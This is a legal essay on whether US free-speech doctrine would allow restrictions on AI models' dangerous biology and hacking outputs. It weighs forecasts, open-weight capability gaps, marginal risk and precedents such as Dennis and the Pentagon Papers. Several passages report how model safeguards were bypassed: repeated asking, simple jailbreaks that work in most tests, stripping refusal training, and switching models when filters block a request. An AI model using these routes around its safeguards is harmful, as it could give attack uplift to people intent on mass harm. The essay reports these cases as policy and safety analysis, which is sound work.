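The government would argue that the risk of an epidemic exists now, even though it is uncertain whether one will happen in 2028. A 1.5% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths would be a serious problem even if no epidemic happened in the next fifty years. Kennedy wrote in *Playboy* that broadcasts create a problem the government can address if they expose children to "the real risk of harmful exposure". No government could prepare for rare disasters if it had to prove that one was coming. The government also doesn't need to prove that 1.5% is exactly right. It could argue that the true figure only has to be high enough to justify a narrow law, and that at least half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk from all causes at 0.3% or more.

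The developer would answer that the surveys measure only what people believe, because there are no past epidemics of this kind from which to calculate a rate. If a judge asked how large the problem was, one qualified forecaster would say "once in 20,000 years" and another "once in a century", and neither would be an outlier. That is a clear example of ambiguous proof. The developer would add that almost no expert gives a probability of zero, so if any positive estimate were enough, the actual-problem requirement would exclude almost nothing.

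The government is right that a well-measured risk should count as an actual problem, but the developer is right that the present evidence falls short. These estimates disagree too much to establish an actual problem by themselves, and the Forecasting Research Institute's own follow-up makes the 1.5% hard to defend as a description of the world today.

Forecasts would be more useful to a state that had already proved the earlier links in the causal chain by experiment. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how the results of a new laboratory trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, against 5% without it, their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI finished, it would rise to 1.3%. A state that ran the trial and got such a result could show the judge a measured effect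 and a forecast of its consequences that experts had made before they knew the result.

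## Whether a restriction helps when the capability is already available

Even if a state ran the better laboratory trial and got the result it hoped for, it would still have to prove that the restriction would prevent harm. A developer could dispute this by pointing to other AI models. If attackers blocked from one model can download another that is just as good, the law would save few lives while still burdening speech.

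### Laws that leave the same harm alone

In *Brown*, the U.S. Supreme Court called California's video game law "wildly underinclusive" and said this was "alone enough to defeat it". The law restricted sellers of video games but not booksellers, cartoonists or film producers. It also let a child play any violent game if a parent, aunt or uncle agreed, and did not require shops to check that the adult was really a relative. "That is not how one addresses a serious social problem," Scalia wrote. He suspected that a state that ignores most of a harm may really be acting against a speaker or an opinion it dislikes.

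Availability can also defeat a law when nobody doubts the legislature's motives, because the restriction may not work. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), reporters in West Virginia had learned the name of a 14-year-old accused of shooting a classmate dead. State law made it a crime for newspapers to print a juvenile defendant's name without a judge's permission, but it did not cover broadcasters, and three radio stations announced the name before the Daily Mail printed it. The Supreme Court ruled against the state without dissent, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that even if the state's interest were of the highest order, the law "does not accomplish its stated purpose".

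In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had published a rape victim's name, which a trainee reporter copied from a report in the sheriff's press room. Florida barred the mass media from publishing such names, and a jury awarded the victim $100,000. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that punishing a newspaper for publishing already public information is unlikely to protect anyone's privacy, and noted that Florida's law did not cover a person who spread the name by word of mouth.

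A developer would quote both newspaper cases, but the facts of *Florida Star* also help the state. Anyone allowed into the press room could have read the victim's name, yet she testified that after the article appeared, her mother received calls from a man who threatened to rape the victim again. Information can be public without having reached the people who would misuse it. A state could argue that this is also true of pathogen research scattered across hundreds of journals until a model collects and explains it. It could add that the newspaper cases protect truthful information about matters of public significance, and that a laboratory protocol may not qualify.

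*Williams-Yulee* is the best precedent for a state that wants to start with part of the problem. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that gaps in a law can cast doubt on the government's motives or show that the law does not advance its aim, but he wrote that a state "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". Florida barred judicial candidates from personally soliciting donations but let them write thank-you notes to donors. The ban survived because it targeted the conduct most likely to damage public confidence. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Court repeated the point under intermediate scrutiny.

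A legislature could therefore begin with the most capable models and leave the rest for later, but it would have more trouble explaining why it had left out open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. The White House's voluntary framework already has this gap, since it reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A voluntary review is unlikely to face strict scrutiny. If Congress made it compulsory and kept the gap, the developer of a closed model would cite Scalia's line about serious social problems to challenge the law as underinclusive.

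### The gap between open and closed models

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) did this for overall capability, using an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

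Most of the public work on dangerous capabilities concerns hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate this summer in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives the newest estimate, for the later GLM-5.3.

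| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

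The private tests may give a longer gap because developers can train their models on material that resembles public questions. A state would prefer the longer figure, since a restriction does more good while attackers have no equal substitute. The gap also depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short exercises, but in a long attack on a simulated company network it got only as far as a model nearly seven months old. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so on its tests open models have been catching up.

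The best open-weight models are now capable enough to affect whether a restriction helps. In July, a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best U.S. models. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 exercises, while the leading models took full control in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 came closer, building working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

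There is much less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than U.S. models and in more detail, but it did not check whether the answers were right. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. There are indirect signs, though, that useful biological knowledge is already downloadable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting and cited an overall gap of four to eight months between closed and open models. By January 2026, an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, had passed o3's overall score in Edwards and Emberson's data. In April 2025, o3 had outscored most of the individual expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test.

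A court might refuse to infer a model's virology ability from its overall score. But the state carries the burden of proof, so it can't rely on nobody having measured the gap. Before it defends a limit on biology answers, it should run the Virology Capabilities Test on the best open-weight models, which would take far less time and money than a laboratory trial.

### Safeguards and foreign releases

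A company that runs its own model can monitor users, filter answers and close accounts. AISI points out that none of these measures works reliably once people can run the model on their own computers. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training easily, and many don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

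Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported similar problems with GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making the release of open models look reckless. But the two government institutes found weak safeguards in other Chinese open-weight models, which makes the result easier to believe.

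Chinese developers do take some precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. After testing with vetted security partners, Z.ai released them under the MIT license, which lets people use and modify the model freely, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It is probably harder for users to restore a reduced ability than to remove a refusal, though they could try to retrain the model.

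If other foreign developers did the same, an American restriction would achieve more, because attackers would have fewer good substitutes. But an American state has little influence over Moonshot or Z.ai. It could forbid companies within its borders to host a foreign model, but that would raise the listener's-rights problem from *Lamont*, and the state still could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

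### Marginal risk and the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. In the earlier formula for a pathogen model, it depends on *p₁ − p₀*, the rise in an attacker's chance of success. The parties would disagree about what *p₀* should include.

The uplift trials gave their control groups the internet but no AI. A developer would argue that this baseline is out of date, because a real attacker in late 2026 can use the internet and a free model that performs like a frontier model from the spring. On this view, the control group should also have the best open-weight model. METR's pilot with two Claude models shows that such a trial is possible.

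The state would object that this baseline lets the danger grow without anyone being responsible for it. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10 percent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Every developer could truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the chance of success would be about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). The state would therefore prefer to compare today's models with a world that has no AI models.

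That comparison is right for judging how dangerous AI has become, but not for judging a law, because a law passed now can't remove the models people already have. To assess the link between the restriction and its benefit, a court should compare what would happen with and without the law. If the law covers one developer, the baseline includes every other company's models. If it covers all future American releases, the baseline includes only the models already in circulation and whatever foreign developers will publish.

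A state can more plausibly argue that a broader law would reduce the risk, but such a law also restricts more speech. Scalia's majority opinion in *Brown* held that a law can be underinclusive for one purpose and overinclusive for another, and that neither fault cures the other. The state's best option is probably a law that covers all developers, whether their models are open or closed, but only for a short list of dangerous outputs.

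A restriction could also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that defenses which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has a point about hospitals, but the state would still have to subtract the lost defensive uses from the benefit it claims. The loss of defensive uses is a much weaker objection to restricting instructions for making a pathogen, which few people need for protection.

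### If most attackers can switch

Suppose a state restricts a dangerous model and enforces the law perfectly, but 60% of would-be misusers can switch to an equivalent model that the law doesn't reach. If each of them would have caused the same amount of added harm, the law prevents at most 40% of that harm. With the invented figures used earlier, in which a model adds one successful attack every 25 years, there would still be about one added attack every 42 years.

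Often the substitute will be worse than the restricted model. Let *s* be the share of misusers who can switch and *r* the substitute's uplift as a fraction of the restricted model's. The most the law can prevent is then:

*1 − s × r*

| Share who can switch (*s*) | Substitute's uplift (*r*) | Most the law can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Equal | 40% |
| 60% | Half as much | 70% |
| 90% | Equal | 10% |
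| 90% | Half as much | 55% |

The capability gap between open and closed models therefore matters as much as the number of people who switch. A state could lose this argument if other models already match the restricted one, but win it if the restricted model is far ahead.

Nobody knows the value of *s*. Switching is cheap for someone with technical skill. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. People without that skill may not know that a better model exists or how to remove its safeguards. A little evidence suggests that even skilled users sometimes don't switch. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report got help from the company's weaker models when its filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. But one case is too little to support an estimate, and the researcher may also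 have used other companies' models.

The people who switch may also be the most dangerous. If the 60% who can switch would have caused 90% of the added harm, a perfectly enforced law would prevent only 10% of it. This would weaken the state's argument most in a case about catastrophe, because the attackers most likely to kill thousands of people are probably also the most able to find and run another model.

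A 40% reduction would still matter a great deal if the state had proved a substantial risk of mass death. Scalia wrote in *Brown* that the government has no compelling interest in each marginal percentage point, but he was discussing a small gap left by an industry's own rules. In the same footnote he said that some gap in compliance is unavoidable, and noted that about 18% of shops in one study still sold alcohol to underage customers. A court that followed that reasoning would not require a law to prevent every violation. Even a law with a large benefit would still have to be the least restrictive way of achieving it.

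### Delay as a benefit

Suppose that no equivalent exists when the law takes effect, but one appears nine months later. The law could prevent all of the added harm during those nine months and at most 40% of it afterward. If the model adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, full protection for nine months would prevent an average of 0.03 attacks. The state could claim a similar benefit each time a more dangerous model appeared, as long as open-weight equivalents kept lagging behind.

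The Supreme Court has upheld a restriction that only delayed speech. The Florida rule in *Went For It* made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims, and a letter that arrives a month after a funeral does less harm than one that arrives on the day. But in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the justices unanimously rejected a judge's order that barred reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confession until the court had chosen a jury, partly because rumors would have spread anyway in a town of 850 people.

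I think a court would count delay as a benefit if the state could show that the danger shrinks during the wait. The state could cite hacking as an example. Fasano and colleagues write that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached attackers about five months later. Repaired flaws stay repaired, so this benefit can outlast the delay.

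The developer would have two answers. First, Anthropic limited access voluntarily, so the only benefit of a law would be any extra time it added, much as voluntary ratings had already achieved some of what California wanted in *Brown*. Second, the repairs create a risk because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so a head start helps only people who install the repairs in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

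Delay is harder to justify for biology. A pathogen is just as deadly if its recipe becomes available nine months later, and nine months is a short time to develop a new vaccine and get it to the public. The state could still argue that fewer months of exposure mean fewer expected attacks, but a judge who already doubted the estimates of those attacks would see only a small improvement in an uncertain number. The state would do better to identify something that it or the federal government would finish in the time gained, and explain why nobody could finish it sooner.

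### Proof that arrives too late

A restriction could do the most good before a dangerous capability spreads, but evidence of harm is thin at that stage because few people have had the chance to misuse it. The evidence may improve later, when anyone who wants the capability can already download it. In *The Progressive*, a 1979 case, the government gave up trying to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb because similar information had been published elsewhere.

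The history of Mythos Preview shows how little time a state may have to restrict a capability before it is publicly available. In April 2026, a state could have offered a court test results and Anthropic's warnings, but no record of attackers using such a model. GLM-5.3's weights were public by September, so a state that sued or legislated in April would have had about five months to win, whereas the final decision in *Brown* came six years after California passed its law.

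Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence that the model is harmless, since a month is a short time and investigators may be unable to tell which model someone ran in private. But the uncertainty would count against the state in court.

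A legislature could partly avoid the problem by regulating the next level of capability and using the spread of the previous level as evidence. If attacks rose measurably after open-weight models learned to build exploits, that would support a law on models that can break into hardened networks, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in the Zero Energy tests. The state would have to act quickly, because if open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, one as capable as Astra could appear by the middle of 2027. AISI says it is uncertain how that gap will change. The law would also have to describe a capability, because a law that named a particular model would soon be obsolete.

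In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a case about online pornography, the Supreme Court sent the case back partly so that the parties could update the trial judge's findings about internet technology, which were five years old. Similarly, a state that proved in 2026 that attackers had no good substitute for a restricted model might have to prove it again at a trial in 2028. A legislature could make each restriction lapse once an equivalent model was freely available, which would make the law easier to defend as narrowly tailored. But a company in Beijing could then end an American restriction by releasing such a model.

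## Irreversible harms and the remedy of more speech

No court can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and no ruling can undo the deaths if someone uses the model to start a pandemic. In free speech cases, courts usually assume that society can tolerate dangerous speech for a while because there will be time to answer it with more speech. A government could argue that it should need less proof when the harm would be irreversible. The U.S. Supreme Court came close to accepting that argument in Dennis v. United States (1951), a now widely criticized decision that upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders.

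### Brandeis and the time to reply

In November 1919 Anita Whitney attended the Oakland convention that founded the California branch of the Communist Labor Party. The delegates voted down a resolution she supported on using the ballot, but she stayed in the party. California convicted her of helping to organize a group that advocated crime to bring about political change, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Whitney v. California* (1927). Justice Edward Sanford wrote for the majority that courts must give "great weight" to the legislature's judgment that such groups were dangerous.

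Justice Louis Brandeis, joined by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, also voted to uphold the conviction, partly because Whitney had not argued at trial that there was no emergency. But Brandeis rejected Sanford's deference. He thought a government could suppress speech only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the speech would cause serious and imminent harm. If there was time to expose falsehoods through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." Even if a legislature declared an emergency, a defendant could always try to show that there was none.

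Brandeis was writing about persuasion, where someone who reads a revolutionary pamphlet can hear the other side before acting on it. More speech would not counter a working protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous, even if the attack were years away. The protocol contains no falsehood to expose, and an article about the harms of pandemics would not make it less useful to someone who wants to cause one.

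A state could therefore argue that imminence matters only because it shows whether another remedy would work in time. On that view, the last chance to stop an open-weight model from spreading comes just before its release, however long an attacker then takes to use it. This is a fair reading of Brandeis's reasoning, but he also recognized remedies besides discussion, writing that a free society should ordinarily prevent crime through education and punishment. In the months between a chatbot's answer and a biological attack, a supplier might refuse an order or the police might make an arrest, and the state would have to show why those remedies were not enough.

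Brandeis also treated seriousness and imminence as separate requirements. He doubted that a state could make it a felony to join a society that taught that people had a moral right to cross unfenced waste land, even if a trespass was imminent. He also wrote that "men feared witches and burnt women" to show that fear of a serious harm was not enough by itself to justify suppressing speech.

### Gravity and probability in *Dennis*

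Other judges gave more weight to the size of the feared harm. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Court upheld the conviction of Benjamin Gitlow, a socialist who had helped publish a revolutionary manifesto. As Chief Justice Fred Vinson later summarized the reasoning, the statute was reasonable because it was reasonable for a state to protect itself from violent overthrow, and the only remaining issue was whether the evidence supported the conviction. Under this reasoning, no one had to estimate how likely the manifesto was to start a revolution.

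The Court returned to the problem after the government prosecuted Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the American Communist Party. They were charged with conspiring to organize the party and to teach that people should overthrow the government, not with trying to overthrow it themselves. Judge Learned Hand, whose appeals court heard the case before the Supreme Court did, had to apply the rule that speech must create a "clear and present danger". According to vLex's *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*, the government had offered no evidence of a present danger of revolution. Hand restated the rule so that courts would ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified as much restriction of speech as was needed to avoid the danger.

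In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's formula and reasoned that a government need not wait until the plotters have made their plans and are waiting for the signal. He compared the situation to a chemical reaction whose ingredients are present, and wrote that the government did not have to wait "until the catalyst is added." As evidence of danger, he cited the party's discipline and international tensions.

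But Vinson did not apply the formula consistently. He denied that the test was the probability of a successful revolution, because even a doomed attempt would do enough damage for Congress to prevent it. Joseph Fornieri concludes in his introduction to Teaching American History's *Dennis v. United States* that Vinson in effect allowed restrictions whatever the probability. More precisely, Vinson combined the catastrophic harm of a successful revolution, which was very unlikely, with the higher probability of a failed attempt, which would have done much less harm. A state could easily make the same mistake with AI by multiplying the deaths from a pandemic by the probability that someone will try to cause one.

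Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but doubted that judges could measure the competing interests. He would have deferred to Congress's choice unless that choice had no reasonable basis. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, objected that the record contained no evidence of the Communists' strength in the United States. He doubted that they could have won an election in a single village and called them "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas". He would have required "plain and objective proof" that the danger was imminent.

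### How a large harm swamps a small probability

Hand's formula resembles a comparison of expected harm with cost:

*p × G > B*

Here *G* is the gravity of the harm, *p* is the amount by which the restriction reduces its probability, and *B* is the burden on speech, measured in the same units as *G*. Vinson conceded that the test was not "a neat, mathematical formulary", and no court has put numbers into it. But a worked example shows what the reasoning implies.

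Suppose a restriction would remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster, and a judge decides by some method that the burden on speech is as bad as losing ten lives. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the restriction saves an expected 0.01 lives and fails the test. If it would kill 100 million, the restriction saves an expected 1,000 lives and passes easily, even though the evidence about probability is the same.

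However small the probability *p*, a harm larger than *B ÷ p* will outweigh *B* in expectation. With these figures, the break-even point is a million deaths. If the probability were one in a billion, it would be ten billion deaths, more than the number of people alive. A government could still justify the restriction by also counting the future generations who would never be born.

The formula also treats doubt very differently from *Playboy*, under which the government loses if the evidence leaves the judge unsure. Suppose a judge thinks a restriction is equally likely to remove a yearly risk of 1% or one of 0.005%. Many forecasters differ by roughly that much on the total risk of a human-caused outbreak. The average of the two risks is just over 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure, so a judge who used that average would let the more alarming estimate decide the case.

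### The turn to imminence

The Court has never formally overruled *Dennis*, but it has largely abandoned the decision's approach to political advocacy. In *Brandenburg* it overruled *Whitney* and held that the government can punish advocacy only if lawless action is intended, imminent and likely. The National Constitution Center says *Brandenburg* finally turned Brandeis's concurrence into settled doctrine. The Court made no exception for very large harms, so a government cannot punish someone for advocating a distant revolution merely because a revolution would be terrible.

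In *Nebraska Press* (1976), the Supreme Court reviewed an order that barred news reports of a murder suspect's confession until a jury was chosen. Chief Justice Burger quoted Hand's formula, then considered how much publicity there would be, whether other measures could have protected the trial, and whether the order would have worked. He accepted that publicity can do grave harm to a defendant. But the trial judge had found only that publicity "could" affect the trial, and was dealing with "factors unknown and unknowable". Nobody had shown the probability of an unfair trial with the certainty that the Court requires for a prior restraint.

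The gravity of the harm made up for thin evidence of its probability in *Dennis* but not in *Nebraska Press*. Burger also wanted evidence that milder measures, such as moving the trial or questioning jurors carefully, would fail, and the lower courts had made no express finding about them. A state that cited Hand's formula in an AI case would have to deal with Burger's version of it, which is much closer to strict scrutiny than Vinson's.

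### The Pentagon Papers

The best-known test for stopping a publication in advance comes from the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The government asked for orders to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against it, 6–3, in an unsigned three-paragraph opinion, explaining little more than that the government had a heavy burden of proof and had not met it.

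Mark and Scher attribute the test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to that unsigned opinion, but it comes from a concurrence by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publishing any of them would "surely" cause such damage to the nation or its people. His test has become influential partly because the other justices in the majority were at least as hard to satisfy. Justices Hugo Black and Douglas would never have allowed an order of this kind.

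Justice William Brennan came closest to discussing a catastrophe. He noted that the government had claimed only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm, and he refused to allow a restraint based on conjecture. He was willing to assume that a government might suppress information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust", even in peacetime, but only if it proved that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause an event of that kind. Publishing a pathogen protocol causes no such event until someone decides to use it, so a government seeking to suppress one would probably fail Brennan's test even if the protocol was accurate.

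White was slightly more open to such orders. He was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he would not allow the orders, "at least in the absence of" a carefully limited authorization from Congress. He also said that losing this case did not mean the government would lose a criminal prosecution after publication. A federal law on dangerous AI outputs would help the government by supplying the kind of authorization that was missing in 1971, but White did not say that such authorization would always be enough.

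### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal trial court in Wisconsin did stop a magazine from publishing technical details about the hydrogen bomb. The Progressive, a political magazine, had planned to print them in an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It." Morland had worked from unclassified sources and interviews, but the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government.

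Warren thought that only a country with a large industrial base could build a hydrogen bomb, but that the article might help a medium-sized country do so faster. In the terms used for AI models, he found some uplift for a few capable actors. He was willing to stop the article on that basis because wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war in which everyone lost every right they had, a far worse mistake than seriously infringing the magazine's rights.

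The case ended before a higher court could review that reasoning. A newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped its suit. The Progressive then printed the article. Nobody has since publicly traced a hydrogen bomb to the article, which is weak evidence that the judge overestimated the danger.

*The Progressive* is the best precedent for a government that wants to restrict technical information to prevent a possible catastrophe, but it is one trial judge's preliminary order and binds no other court. The case also involved a weapon whose effects were well known. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one.

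### Arguments for a catastrophe rule

The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner gave the most systematic argument for weighing gravity against probability. In *Free Speech in an Economic Perspective* (1986), he rewrote Hand's formula so that a government may restrict speech if:

*V + E < P × L ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ*

*V* is the value of the lost speech, *E* is the cost of mistakes in telling harmful speech from valuable speech, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is its size. The formula discounts the harm for delay, with *i* as the yearly discount rate and *n* as the number of years until it occurs. At a rate of 5%, a harm ten years away counts for about 61% of its full size. Under *Brandenburg*, a delay that long protects the speaker completely, while Posner would count it as a moderate point in the speaker's favor. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he argued that some loss of civil liberty could be worth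 accepting to reduce risks such as bioterrorism.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has been more critical of precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a rule against taking risks gives no guidance when there are risks on every side, including those created by regulation. But he accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes and, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), for irreversible harms. Sometimes it makes sense to accept some loss to keep an option open. A legislature that delays the release of a model's weights can allow it later, but it cannot undo the release once it has happened.

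Irreversibility is also part of why Mark and Scher worry about regulating only after a disaster. Societies adapted after the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, but they doubt that people could recover similarly from losing control of a system more intelligent than themselves. Mark and Scher do not ask the courts for a new constitutional rule. But if they are right, a court that requires the usual proof may not get it until after the disaster it is supposed to help prevent.

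Salib wants a margin of safety for the same reason, and warns that a law narrowed to survive strict scrutiny would provide much less safety than one written mainly to be effective. This is a strong practical argument for a more lenient test, but it doesn't show that the danger is large enough to justify one, and a legislature could make the same argument about almost any speech it feared.

### Arguments against it

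*Dennis* is the most obvious objection. Using Hand's formula, the Court upheld prison sentences for political advocacy, most of them five years, although the government had not shown that the speech was likely to lead to a revolution. Frankfurter, who voted to uphold the convictions, admitted that they would discourage loyal citizens from supporting some of the reforms the Communists wanted. Black hoped in dissent that a later Court would restore First Amendment freedoms "in calmer times", but the defendants had served their sentences by the time that happened.

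Governments also exaggerate threats, sometimes sincerely. Erwin Griswold, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the papers' publication. Officials who fail to prevent a disaster face blame, while few people notice when a needless restriction blocks useful speech. A lenient rule for catastrophes would give officials a reason to describe every danger as a possible catastrophe.

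Another problem with the arithmetic is that almost any speech has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. Suppose a government claims that a pamphlet against nuclear weapons weakens deterrence and raises the chance of nuclear war by one in ten million. If the war would kill a billion people, the expected loss is 100 lives, and the formula could justify banning the pamphlet. Its author could reply that the pamphlet makes war less likely by the same amount. Nobody can measure either effect, so the result depends on which claim the judge finds more convincing.

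The same is true of scientific information. A model that explains virology might help an attacker, but it might also help someone develop a vaccine that stops a pandemic. If a court multiplies a small probability by millions of deaths on one side, it has to do the same on the other, as Sunstein's criticism of precaution implies. Posner's *V* covers this in principle, but a government defending its law has little reason to look for the deaths that the law might cause.

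These objections are strongest against a general rule for all speech and weaker against a rule limited to detailed instructions for weapons, which would not have covered either the Communist leaders or the pamphlet. Loss of control is a harder case, since a law meant to prevent it might restrict publishing AI research, including research that helps people control AI systems.

### Rules in between

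A court or legislature could require a minimum probability before the size of a harm counts. A threshold of 0.1% a year would exclude the nuclear pamphlet and prevent a very large number of possible deaths from deciding every case. The rule would have to specify the period and the models it covered, because a yearly risk of 0.1% becomes about 1% over ten years (1 − 0.999¹⁰), and a risk that is above the threshold for all frontier models together may be below it for each one. It would also have to count only the risk that the restriction could remove. Expert forecasts could not reliably show whether an AI law met such a threshold, because the experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten.

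An expiry date makes a mistaken restriction easier to undo, which fits Sunstein's argument for keeping options open. A legislature might ban certain outputs for two years and require a new vote, with new evidence, to extend the ban. But legislatures often renew temporary powers. Congress repeatedly extended temporary surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001, some of which did not lapse until 2020. An expiry date also does not excuse weak evidence at the start. The order in *Nebraska Press* was due to end within months, but Burger still treated it as a serious restraint because the government had imposed the delay.

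A duty to update the evidence would make renewal less automatic. The law could require an agency to repeat its tests on current models every six months, publish what it safely can, and lift the restriction if the results no longer support it. This would suit AI better than most subjects because the tests are fairly quick and the models change fast. The agency would also need a budget for uplift trials, because repeating tests on the models alone would show nothing new about what people can do with them.

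Some of these proposals are available under present doctrine and others are not.

| Proposal | Possible now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let the restriction expire unless the legislature renews it | Yes | It limits the burden on speech, but the government must still prove its case |
| Require regular retesting | Yes | It keeps the evidence current |
| Add a minimum probability to the other requirements | Yes | It gives speakers extra protection |
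| Treat an expert estimate above the minimum as sufficient proof | Probably not | *Brown* requires evidence that the speech causes the harm |
| Let gravity make up for doubtful evidence | No | Under *Playboy* and *Brown*, uncertainty counts against the government |
| Make developers prove that a model is safe | No, if its outputs are protected speech | The government has the burden of proof |
| Block a publication because it might cause a catastrophe | No | A majority in the Pentagon Papers case required near-certain harm |

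Requiring developers to prove safety would be the largest change in practice. Mark and Scher want companies to show that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must for a new medicine. But the government would have to justify each refusal. A regulator could require test results, but it would have to approve the model if those results left the danger uncertain. Only the Supreme Court could change that rule, and the rule would not apply if the Court decided that a model's outputs or weights are not protected speech.

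Under current doctrine, a judge can give some weight to the severity of a harm. The prospect of mass deaths easily makes the government's interest compelling. Severity should also affect how large a benefit the government has to prove, since a small reduction in the risk of a pandemic is worth more than a small reduction in the number of teenagers who buy violent games. The government would still have to prove that the reduction was real. A well-measured fall in risk from 0.3% to 0.2% a year might be enough to justify a narrow law, but a guess that the law might reduce the risk further would not be.

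The best basis for a new exception is probably the "truly extraordinary circumstances" that Thomas mentioned in *Paxton* but did not define. If the Court extended that exception to AI, it could avoid repeating *Dennis* by covering only technical instructions with little lawful use and requiring direct evidence for every step that researchers can safely test. It could then accept expert judgment on questions that researchers cannot ethically test, such as whether an attacker would manage to release a pathogen.
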